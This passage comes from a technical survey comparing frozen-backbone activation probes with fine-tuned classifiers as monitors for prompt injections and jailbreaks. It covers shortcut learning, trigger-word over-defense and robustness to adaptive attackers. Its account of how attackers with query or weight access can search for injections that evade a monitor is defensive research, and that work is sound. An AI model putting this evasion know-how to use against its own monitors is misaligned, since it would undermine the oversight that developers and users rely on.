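| Without Mosscap | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Without Jayavibhav | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Retention | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Feature B gets nearly all its weight from Mosscap. Fomin classed features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts and 0.7 gives 28.

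Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is misleading. If only one dataset contains attacks in tool outputs, a feature that correctly detects those attacks will lose much of its weight when that dataset is missing.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize features that reveal the dataset to a second classifier | +0.4 |
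| Remove the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the identified SAE shortcuts to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the directions that identify datasets raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points. Some of the directions that identify datasets evidently also help to identify attacks, so a builder can't solve the problem simply by deleting them.

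Removing all the identified shortcuts from the Llama monitor barely changed its mean AUROC on mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The analysis covered only the most heavily weighted of the SAE's 131,072 features, so others may carry the same information about the source. We would also expect little change if much of the gap came from unfamiliar kinds of attack.

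### Does a larger head generalize worse?

Fomin also trained a two-layer MLP on the same Llama activations. The MLP has more than two million trained parameters, compared with about 4,000 for the linear probe, but its AUROC on datasets left out of training was 0.841, against 0.912 for the probe. The extra capacity might have let the MLP learn more patterns specific to its training datasets. If so, training the backbone could carry the same risk, since it adds far more capacity.

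The accuracy figures only weakly support this explanation. The MLP was more accurate than the linear probe on 11 of the 17 datasets and less accurate on four. Over all prompts, its accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe. Much of the shortfall came from LLMail, where the MLP caught 46% of attacks and the linear probe caught 71%. Differences in scale between the 17 separately trained MLPs may also have lowered the pooled AUROC.

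In David and Fomin's later tests, MLP probes that combined information from all tokens did better than probes that averaged over tokens. This held at both layers they tested in each of three models. At one Llama layer, for example, the AUROC was 0.934 versus 0.920. So more capacity in the head does not consistently hurt generalization, though it hasn't solved the problem either.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers on the same prompts

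Fomin compared the Llama probe with two fine-tuned classifiers from Meta, PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) and LlamaGuard (8 billion). The table shows the percentage of attacks caught when the probe's threshold is set so that its false positive rate on the harmless datasets matches each classifier's.

| Attack type | PromptGuard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Probe (0.4%) | LlamaGuard (3.0% false positives) | Probe (3.0%) |
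|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 |
| Injections in outside text | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 |

The probe beat LlamaGuard on everything except harmful requests, which are LlamaGuard's speciality. According to Fomin's summary, the probe also leads PromptGuard 2 on injections in outside text, but the probe caught fewer of them than PromptGuard 2 at a matched false positive rate.

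Two smaller fine-tuned detectors failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of injections in outside text. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Prompting the frozen Llama model for a verdict had the same trade-off. Depending on the prompt's wording, the model caught between 11% and 93% of these injections, with false positive rates between 0.5% and 18.9%. With three worked examples in the prompt, it caught 46% at a false positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68% at about the same false positive rate.

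The backbones and training data also differ, as in most earlier comparisons. The fine-tuned detectors' training data may include some of the test datasets or omit whole kinds of attack.

### Probes trained on only two datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested much narrower training data. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and their malicious prompts came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset to train a support vector machine on the final layer's activation at the last token. A support vector machine separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

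They then tested the probes on Dolly, a harmless dataset, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. The table shows the ranges across seven models.

| Malicious training data | Accuracy on the training datasets' test prompts | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

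Naive Bayes classifiers, which used only counts of words and short word sequences, were 84% to 100% accurate on test prompts from their training datasets. Most exceeded 95%. This shows that a monitor could pass such a test without representing harm, although it doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues.

To separate form from content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace dangerous words with harmless ones but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original malicious prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites into a different form, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

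The probes clearly depended on sentence form and individual words. However, the paraphrasing test covered only harmless prompts, so a probe that classified everything in the new form as harmless would also have scored well. The training data also didn't include harmless requests phrased like those in the malicious datasets, so training did little to make the probes separate form from intent.

### How much do the test conditions explain?

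Using the final layer explains little of the collapse. When Wang and colleagues used a middle layer in three of the models, the probes caught 32% to 46% of AdvBench, compared with 34% to 43% using the final layer.

Which token the probe reads can matter more. In Fomin's study, moving the Llama probe from the end of the user's message to the end of the full prompt raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, with slightly fewer false positives on harmless datasets. The same change cut detection on LLMail from 71% to 29%, so neither position is best for every attack.

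Small training sets alone don't explain the collapse either. Wu and Wei built pairs of requests that share many of their words but differ in whether they are harmful, such as a question about printing realistic banknotes and one about printing stage money. A probe using all layers of a frozen Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with about 920 labelled examples, similar to the number Wang and colleagues used. Reaching 0.95 took about 19,000. When Wu and Wei put the requests inside jailbreak templates, even 0.85 took about 61,000. These results show that a probe on a frozen backbone can learn much of the distinction from a small dataset if the easy cues are mostly absent. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, however, so the results don't show how well the probes would transfer.

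Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) test transfer from a small dataset more directly in *Beyond AUROC*. They trained linear probes on 1,600 prompts from six datasets, then tested them on 12 families of jailbreaks left out of training. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95 on four models. More varied training prompts may explain why these probes did better than those of Wang and colleagues, but the studies also used different tests and measures.

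Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can be low even when a probe ranks prompts well. But the choice of threshold can't fully explain their results, because in 9 of their 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts. With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, for example, it flagged 10.2% of Dolly prompts and no HarmBench prompts. Lowering that probe's threshold could catch harmful prompts, but it would still flag at least 10.2% of the harmless ones.

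Even so, these two rates only narrow the AUROC to between 0 and about 0.90. The true positive rate is zero up to a false positive rate of 0.102, but it could then jump straight to 1 or stay at zero until the false positive rate reaches 1. The AUROC could therefore reflect a complete collapse or only a moderate loss.

Linear probes can have high AUROCs and still miss most harmful requests at a low false positive rate. On HarmBench, David and Fomin's linear probes, trained on the other benchmarks, had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.85 and 0.89 on three models. These look like moderate losses, but at a 1% false positive rate the probes caught only 24%, 17% and 31% of the harmful requests. Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probes also had high AUROCs, but caught on average only 19% to 42% of jailbreaks at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives.

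A threshold can also fail when the harmless traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, but the linear probes flagged 12% to 20% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Gate AI, an evaluation described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), checks for this problem by fixing one threshold at a low false positive rate and testing it on left-out datasets.

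### Changing the data while the backbone stays frozen

A frozen model may contain the right information even when a probe on it fails. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. This doesn't prove that a linear probe could extract the answer from a single activation, because the models performed further computation after receiving the question.

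*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested the role of training data more directly by adding matched harmless examples to it. These included clean twins (copies of attacked conversations without the attack) and look-alikes (harmless texts that resemble attacks). In applications that appeared in training, a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. The study's own probe, trained with the matched examples, flagged 17% and 11% and still caught nearly all plain-text attacks.

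The two probes used different classifiers, but most of the improvement came from the data. When the researchers trained their own classifier on the standard data, it still flagged 57% of twins and 96% of look-alikes. The matched examples provide harmless prompts in the malicious format, which the two-feature case lacks. Training on them penalizes a head that relies on format but not one that relies on intent.

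Freezing prevents narrow training data from damaging the backbone's features, but the head can still give most of its weight to the wrong ones. Because the useful features remain, a builder who discovers the mistake can often correct it by collecting counterexamples and retraining only the head.

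## Are fine-tuned monitors more biased by narrow attack data?

Fine-tuned monitors often flag harmless text because it contains words or formats common in attacks, an error known as over-defense. In theory, training the backbone can make this bias worse, because the monitor can then learn shortcuts in its features as well as its head. The experimental evidence is less clear, since some fine-tuned monitors hardly ever make this error and some classifiers with fixed features make it as often as other fine-tuned monitors do. Very few studies train both kinds of monitor on the same attack data.

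### How a shortcut can enter the features

In the earlier two-feature example, the format feature s is 3 in the malicious dataset and −3 in the harmless one, while the intent feature m is 1 or −1. A probe's score stays proportional to 3s + m. Suppose fine-tuning can also rescale each feature, so that the score is

w₁·a·s + w₂·c·m

The head weights w₁ and w₂ start at 0, and the scales a and c start at 1. Each training step raises w₁ in proportion to 3a and raises a in proportion to 3w₁, so the format weight and the format feature speed up each other's growth. Intent grows in the same way, but without the factor of 3. With very small steps, the total weight on format divided by the total weight on intent is

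w₁a / w₂c = 3 + 4 sinh²(2τ)

Here τ increases during training, and sinh(x) is (e^x − e^−x)/2. The ratio starts at 3, the probe's value, and keeps rising. It is 4.1 when the monitor scores its malicious training prompts at 0.97, and 5.7 when it scores them at 0.9994.

By that second point, fine-tuning has enlarged the format feature by 70% and the intent feature by only 7%. A builder who then discovers the mistake and retrains only the head has worse features than one who froze the backbone.

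The same arithmetic would favour intent if the pretrained backbone represented intent more strongly than format. Fine-tuning can also build a better intent feature if the training data include counterexamples. So training the backbone can make a shortcut worse, as it did in Trivedi and colleagues' image classifiers, but it doesn't have to.

### Trigger words and NotInject

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) introduced a test for over-defense in monitors that detect prompt injections. They looked for words, such as "ignore", that rank much higher by frequency in attack datasets than in harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed words unrelated to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining trigger words, and people checked the results. The test set, NotInject, has 339 prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

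The table shows their results as percentages. Llama Guard 3 is a general safety monitor, and GPT-4o is a chat model that they prompted for a verdict. The others are dedicated injection detectors.

| Monitor | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
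| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |

Every NotInject prompt is harmless, so a monitor that never flags anything would score perfectly. Llama Guard 3 comes close, but it also misses most attacks. PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flag most ordinary harmless prompts too, so trigger words can explain only part of their errors. ProtectAI v2 is a clearer case of trigger-word bias, because its false positive rate triples when trigger words are present.

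Li and Liu also examined ProtectAI v2's attention weights on a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The model put very high weight on "ignore" and flagged the question. This fits the shortcut explanation, but attention weights don't prove that the word caused the model to flag it.

Their own monitor, InjecGuard, is a fully fine-tuned DeBERTa model, a small text encoder. They trained it on about 77,000 prompts from 20 public datasets and some synthetic additions, then corrected it in three steps:

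1. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the trained monitor on its own. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the monitor flagged revealed a bias.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens.
3. They added these prompts to the training data and retrained the monitor from scratch.

The correction reduced the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 35.7% to 12.7% and slightly raised the share of attacks caught. Fine-tuning the existing monitor on the new data, instead of starting again, still left 31.9% flagged. The shortcut may have entered the backbone's weights and been hard to remove, but a shorter or gentler second round of training could also produce this result.

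The bias was also sensitive to small changes in the data. Before the correction, adding 435 synthetic examples in formats such as emails and JSON files raised the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 24.8% to 35.7%. The examples were meant to improve detection in rare formats, and the share of attacks caught did rise, from 70.2% to 76.0%.

GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and the corrective training examples, using the same instructions. InjecGuard's improvement may therefore be smaller on harmless text from other sources.

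### Removing the trigger words

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the trigger words more directly by deleting them from the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three each. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts flagged.

| Monitor | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
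| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Fmops | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues interpret these results as causal evidence that the monitors respond to surface patterns. The deletions removed more than half of the false alarms for ProtectAI v2 and PromptGuard 2, which supports this interpretation, but most false alarms remained for the other three monitors. LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 9.1% of ordinary ones, so it must have responded to something else, such as the edited prompts' topic or GPT-4o-mini's style.

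LakeraGuard's results also differ between the two studies. It flagged about 42 of the 339 prompts in Li and Liu's test, but about 66 of only the 113 hardest prompts in the later test. Lakera may have changed its commercial service between the tests.

The same study compared chat models before and after fine-tuning to resist prompt injections. The comparison shows that training on attack data can put a new shortcut into a model's weights, although these models are not monitors. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a method called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6% of the time. Attacks usually come late in StruQ's training prompts, so the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever comes last. A probe trained on the same prompts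 might have learned the same cue from frozen features, but the researchers didn't train one.

### A fix that doesn't transfer

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested over-defense on harmless prompts. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, on topics such as security and system prompts, and wrote another 600 to resemble attacks. They trained three detectors on the same 27,093 prompts, then retrained the two fine-tuned ones with 419 added hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble attacks).

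The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts flagged at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs. F1 is measured on test prompts from the same sources as the training data.

| Detector | F1 | Public prompts | Written prompts | Public, after hard negatives | Written, after hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 31.4 | 48.1 | 31.0 | 0.1 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.983 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 1.2 |
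| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.966 | 46.2 | 33.2 | not tested | not tested |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts, which resemble them, but helped much less on the public prompts. The decrease in DistilBERT's false alarms on the public prompts was not statistically significant across the five runs. Varying the number of hard negatives from 100 to 419 made no systematic difference, so adding more of the same kind is unlikely to help. Shire and Kim didn't test hard negatives taken from the public collections, which might have worked better.

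Choosing a different threshold didn't solve the problem either. A search found no threshold for any detector that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest flagging rates the detectors could reach at that F1 averaged between 23% and 28%. DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless test prompts scores of at least 0.9, so these errors were far from the decision boundary.

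One likely cause is wording that resembles an instruction, such as asking the model to act as a character. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts with such wording and 25% of those without it. The source of a prompt had a separate, smaller effect.

The word-frequency detector provides a limited test of whether training the features causes over-defense. Its features are fixed counts of words and word pairs, and training changes only their weights. It flagged about as many public prompts as DistilBERT, and more than DeBERTa. When the researchers wrapped harmless prompts in JSON, surrounded them with other text or added a prefix that looked like a system instruction, all three detectors flagged 78% to 81% of them. A monitor can therefore be severely over-defensive even when its features aren't trained. However, word counts can't represent intent well, and a probe on a language model might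 do much better.

### Recent guard models

Some fine-tuned guard models make almost no errors on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models on its 339 prompts. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, and Google's ShieldGemma wrongly flagged none. Llama Guard 3 flagged one, NemoGuard two, Llama Guard 4 three, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard five each. Granite Guardian flagged the most, 20, including 12 of the 113 prompts with three trigger words.

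The guards may still rely on shortcuts despite these low numbers. They detect harmful content, such as violence or hate speech, whereas the monitors in the earlier tables detect injected instructions. A word like "ignore" probably predicts little in a content-safety dataset, so a guard trained on one is unlikely to learn it as a cue.

Several of the same guards flagged many more prompts on PHTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. The smaller Granite Guardian model flagged 72%, WildGuard 23%, the largest Qwen3Guard model 20%, LLaDA-Guard 12% and Llama Guard 3 only 5%. A test for over-defense has to use the cues that predict harm in the monitor's own training data.

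The training objective may also matter. Most guard models learn to predict a one-word verdict, which they can often get right from a few suspicious words. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard to predict the words of the text under each label, and it scores a text by

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Every word in the text contributes to this score, so a single alarming word should matter less. The method adapts the backbone with LoRA, which shows that a fine-tuned monitor can avoid trigger-word errors. ShieldGemma also avoided them with an ordinary verdict, so the new objective isn't necessary.

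### LoRA against full fine-tuning

If training more of the backbone makes a monitor more biased, full fine-tuning should do worse than LoRA. Alderete and colleagues provide the most careful comparison of the two methods. They used two 400-million-parameter Ettin models with the same pretraining data, tokenizer and number of layers. One is an encoder, which uses the text on both sides of each token, and the other is a decoder, which uses only the preceding text.

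The researchers trained both models on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a human-labeled safety dataset, and did up to 15 runs per configuration. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe prompts a model catches and the share of safe prompts it lets through. Random guessing would score 50%.

At learning rates taken from earlier research, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA on new Aegis prompts, except when the decoder also learned to write reasons. The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder and chose the best on separate validation data. With these rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference was well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance for equivalence. LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate, so comparing the methods without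 tuning the learning rate can make LoRA look worse than it is.

The next table shows how the models did on other data, using the original learning rates. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of them disguised the way jailbreak prompts are. The OR-Bench column gives the percentage of 15,000 harmless but harmful-looking prompts that each model flagged. The last row is Ministral 3 8B, a general chat model that the researchers prompted for a verdict without giving it any safety training of their own.

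| Model and output | Training | Aegis 2.0 accuracy | WildJailbreak accuracy | OR-Bench harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new head | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| Encoder, new head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 27.1 |
| Decoder, new head | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Decoder, new head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Decoder, written verdict | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, written verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 45.7 |
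| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 29.1 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 34.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, written verdict | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 2.6 |

Full fine-tuning trains about fifty times as many weights as LoRA, yet it flagged fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts in three of the four pairs. If more trained weights meant more bias, we would expect the opposite. But the evidence is weak because the results varied widely between runs and the learning rates put LoRA at a disadvantage.

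Training the decoder to write a sentence explaining its verdict (the "verdict and reason" rows) had a larger effect. It raised LoRA's accuracy on Aegis by 4.0 points and cut its false alarms on OR-Bench from 66% to 29%. The decoder writes the reason after the verdict, so the reason can't influence the verdict in use, and the benefit must come from training.

To find out why the reasons helped, Alderete and colleagues replaced them in the LoRA decoder's training data. A fixed sentence of about the same length gave no gain in accuracy. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the original gain, and reasons taken from any prompt gave 42%. The specific content of a reason therefore matters, but it doesn't account for the whole gain. The 4.0-point gain may be an overestimate, because LoRA without reasons did 1.7 points better at half the learning rate, and the researchers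 didn't retrain the version with reasons at that rate.

All eight trained configurations beat the prompted 8B model's written verdict on Aegis, but they were 8 to 23 points behind it on WildJailbreak. They also flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3% in its three output formats. The 8B model still caught 95% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench when it gave only a verdict, so its low false positive rate didn't come from rarely flagging anything.

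Changing the threshold would not close this gap for the models with a new head. With thresholds set to catch the same share of harmful prompts as the 8B model, they flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as it did.

These results show that training on one dataset can produce a monitor that does well on that dataset and badly elsewhere, but not that freezing would have prevented this. The 8B model is about twenty times larger, comes from a different family and may have seen the test prompts in pretraining. The 3,363 repeated unsafe prompts in the training data may also have encouraged false alarms.

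The study didn't test a classifier on frozen features. Apart from the 8B model, its only untrained baselines are the original Ettin models, whose verdicts came from the probabilities they assigned to the words "safe" and "unsafe". They scored 51.5% and 48.0%, close to chance. A probe on those models could still have done well, since Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes can far outperform the verdicts of the model they are trained on.

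### Frozen and trained backbones on the same attack data

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuned and frozen-backbone monitors on an unfamiliar kind of prompt injection, an instruction that stays dormant until a later trigger, such as the user saying thanks. PromptGuard 2 and PIGuard, the successor to InjecGuard, are fine-tuned. *PIShield* (2025) is a linear classifier on activations from an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a false positive rate of 1%, none of the three caught more than 52.7% of these attacks.

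Freezing the backbone was therefore not enough to make the probe reliable on a new kind of attack. The three monitors differ in both backbone and training data, so the test can't isolate the effect of freezing. Training data had a large effect. Once retrained on examples of the new attack, the encoder-based monitors cut its success rate against an AI agent from 34.3% with no monitor to between 7.5% and 8.1%.

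Fine-tuned monitors have missed many attacks in other tests too. In *PIShield*'s tests, PIGuard flagged only 0.7% of clean text but missed 70% of injections. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned TinyLlama model had an F1 of 0.98 on known attacks but missed 85% of attacks in another test. A low false positive rate on harmless look-alikes therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor has learned to recognize intent.

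We found no experiment that trains a probe and fine-tunes the same backbone on the same prompt-attack data, then tests both on datasets left out of training. Similar comparisons on other tasks mostly favour training the backbone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B outperformed a probe on the same model when tested on data from new sources. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA monitors also kept their advantage over linear probes on medical answers, a subject missing from their training data.

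Those results may not carry over to attack detection. In both studies, the positive and negative training examples came from the same sources, so a monitor couldn't separate them by recognizing the source. When attack datasets contain only malicious prompts, both a probe and a fine-tuned model can take that shortcut. Repeating Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test with LoRA adapters on the same Llama backbone would show which of the two relies on it more.

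## Which kind of monitor better withstands deliberate attack?

Neither a frozen nor a fine-tuned backbone reliably protects a monitor from deliberate evasion. Experiments on image classifiers show that freezing can preserve a backbone's resistance to attack, but an ordinary backbone may have no such resistance. Probes on the monitored model's activations often rank disguised attacks better than text guards do, but they lose this advantage if attackers can practise on a similar probe.

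### Unfamiliar attacks and adaptive attackers

A leave-one-dataset-out test measures how often a monitor fails on attacks that nobody designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker searches for those failures. Even if a monitor catches 99% of the variants of some attack, an attacker who can check 200 independent variants has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of finding at least one that gets through.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, call an attack adaptive if the attacker uses the output of the monitor, or of a similar one, to build it. What an attacker can do depends on access:

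- **No-box:** The attacker knows how the monitor works but can't query it. The attacker can still build a substitute and practise on that.
- **Black-box:** The attacker can submit text to the monitor and observe its scores or decisions.
- **White-box:** The attacker has the monitor's weights and can calculate how a change to the text affects the score.

The provider has some control over this access. Users can learn the monitor's decisions if the provider visibly blocks answers when the monitor flags something, but not if it only logs the flags silently. Publishing a guard model gives everyone white-box access to it. Access to the monitored model also matters for a probe, because anyone with that model's weights can train a similar probe.

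### Can a classifier inherit robustness from a frozen backbone?

The idea that a classifier can inherit robustness comes from research on images. Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by searching for such changes during training and teaching the network to classify the altered images correctly.

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with an adversarially trained network that correctly classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary network classified none of the attacked images correctly. The researchers then reset some of the adversarially trained network's 17 blocks of layers, working backwards from the last, and retrained them on unaltered images. The network stayed robust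 when they retrained only the last few blocks, but its robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more.

They then moved networks trained on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, to CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on ordinary and attacked images.

| Backbone | Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Head only | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Head only | 72.1% | 17.7% |
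| Adversarially trained | All layers, almost no penalty | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| Adversarially trained | All layers, moderate penalty | 79.4% | 17.6% |

With a moderate penalty on changes to the backbone's features, the fully trained network was as robust as the frozen one and 7 points more accurate on ordinary images. Training the backbone therefore doesn't have to destroy its robustness.

Freezing the backbone does not always preserve robustness either. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, pointed out that the earlier evidence for retraining only the head was narrow, and repeated the test on more networks. They froze each backbone and retrained the head on ordinary images from the original dataset. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 33.4% to 20.4% for one network, and from 22.9% to 8.7% for another trained against larger attacks.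 A network trained against much smaller attacks lost only about 1 percentage point, and ImageNet networks lost between 1 and 6.

Accuracy on ordinary images usually rose, which suggests that the backbones contained some features that were useful but easy to attack. The original heads would have learned to avoid these features during adversarial training, but nothing in the new heads' training would have discouraged using them.

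### How far an attack can move the features

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition under which a linear head is safe. For a monitor with logit z = w·h + b and a threshold at logit t, an attack can't change the decision if it moves the activation vector h by less than

|z − t| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. If z is 3, t is 0 and ‖w‖ is 0.5, the attack has to move h by at least 6. Freezing the backbone fixes how far each attack can move h, so training the head can change only how far the attack has to move it.

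The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their tests, only 13% of images met it, yet 42% survived the attacks.

Nern and colleagues then compared probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on two adversarially trained backbones. They trained on ordinary images for each new task. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Backbone's training data | New task | Probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
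|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 56.2% | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 56.8% | 7.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 38.4% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 85.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

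Monitors with a frozen backbone withstood attack better than fine-tuned ones on all three tasks with the CIFAR-100 backbone, but much worse on two tasks with the ImageNet backbone. The attacks on the ImageNet backbone were an eighth as large, so the results for the two backbones aren't directly comparable.

The ImageNet backbone was robust only on images like those in its training data. The largest shift an attack could cause in its features averaged 1.3 on ImageNet photographs, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, whose small pictures the researchers had enlarged. Full fine-tuning cut the Fashion-MNIST figure to 9.0. A frozen backbone can therefore pass on robustness only if it is robust on the kind of data the new classifier receives.

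A language model may not meet this condition. Nern and colleagues noted that developers of models trained on very large datasets had not yet adopted adversarial training, probably because of its cost. Later safety training may have added some robustness, but a builder would have to measure it.

Research on text classifiers also shows that fine-tuning can increase or decrease robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten models before and after fine-tuning. Eight, all with the BERT architecture, became less robust, by an average of 17%. The other two, which used the Electra architecture, became more robust.

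Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked film-review classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT classified only 38.1% of the attacked reviews correctly. Adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 74.8%, or to 77.2% when the model was also encouraged to retain information from its pretrained features. These results show that training the backbone can add robustness if the training includes attacks, but not how a frozen BERT would have compared.

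### A frozen monitor trained to resist attacks

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, tested a monitor with a frozen backbone against adaptive prompt injections. It removes suspicious sentences from the emails, web pages and other text that an AI agent processes. For each sentence, a frozen text encoder φ supplies two vectors:

φ(sentence)

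φ(user's request + text) − φ(user's request + text without the sentence)

The second vector measures how the sentence changes the meaning of the whole, given what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues trained only a small MLP on the two vectors.

The comparison between this monitor and fine-tuned detectors used two sets of agent tasks. In the adaptive attacks, a program used feedback from the defended agent to rewrite the injected instructions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of tasks the agent completed without an attack.

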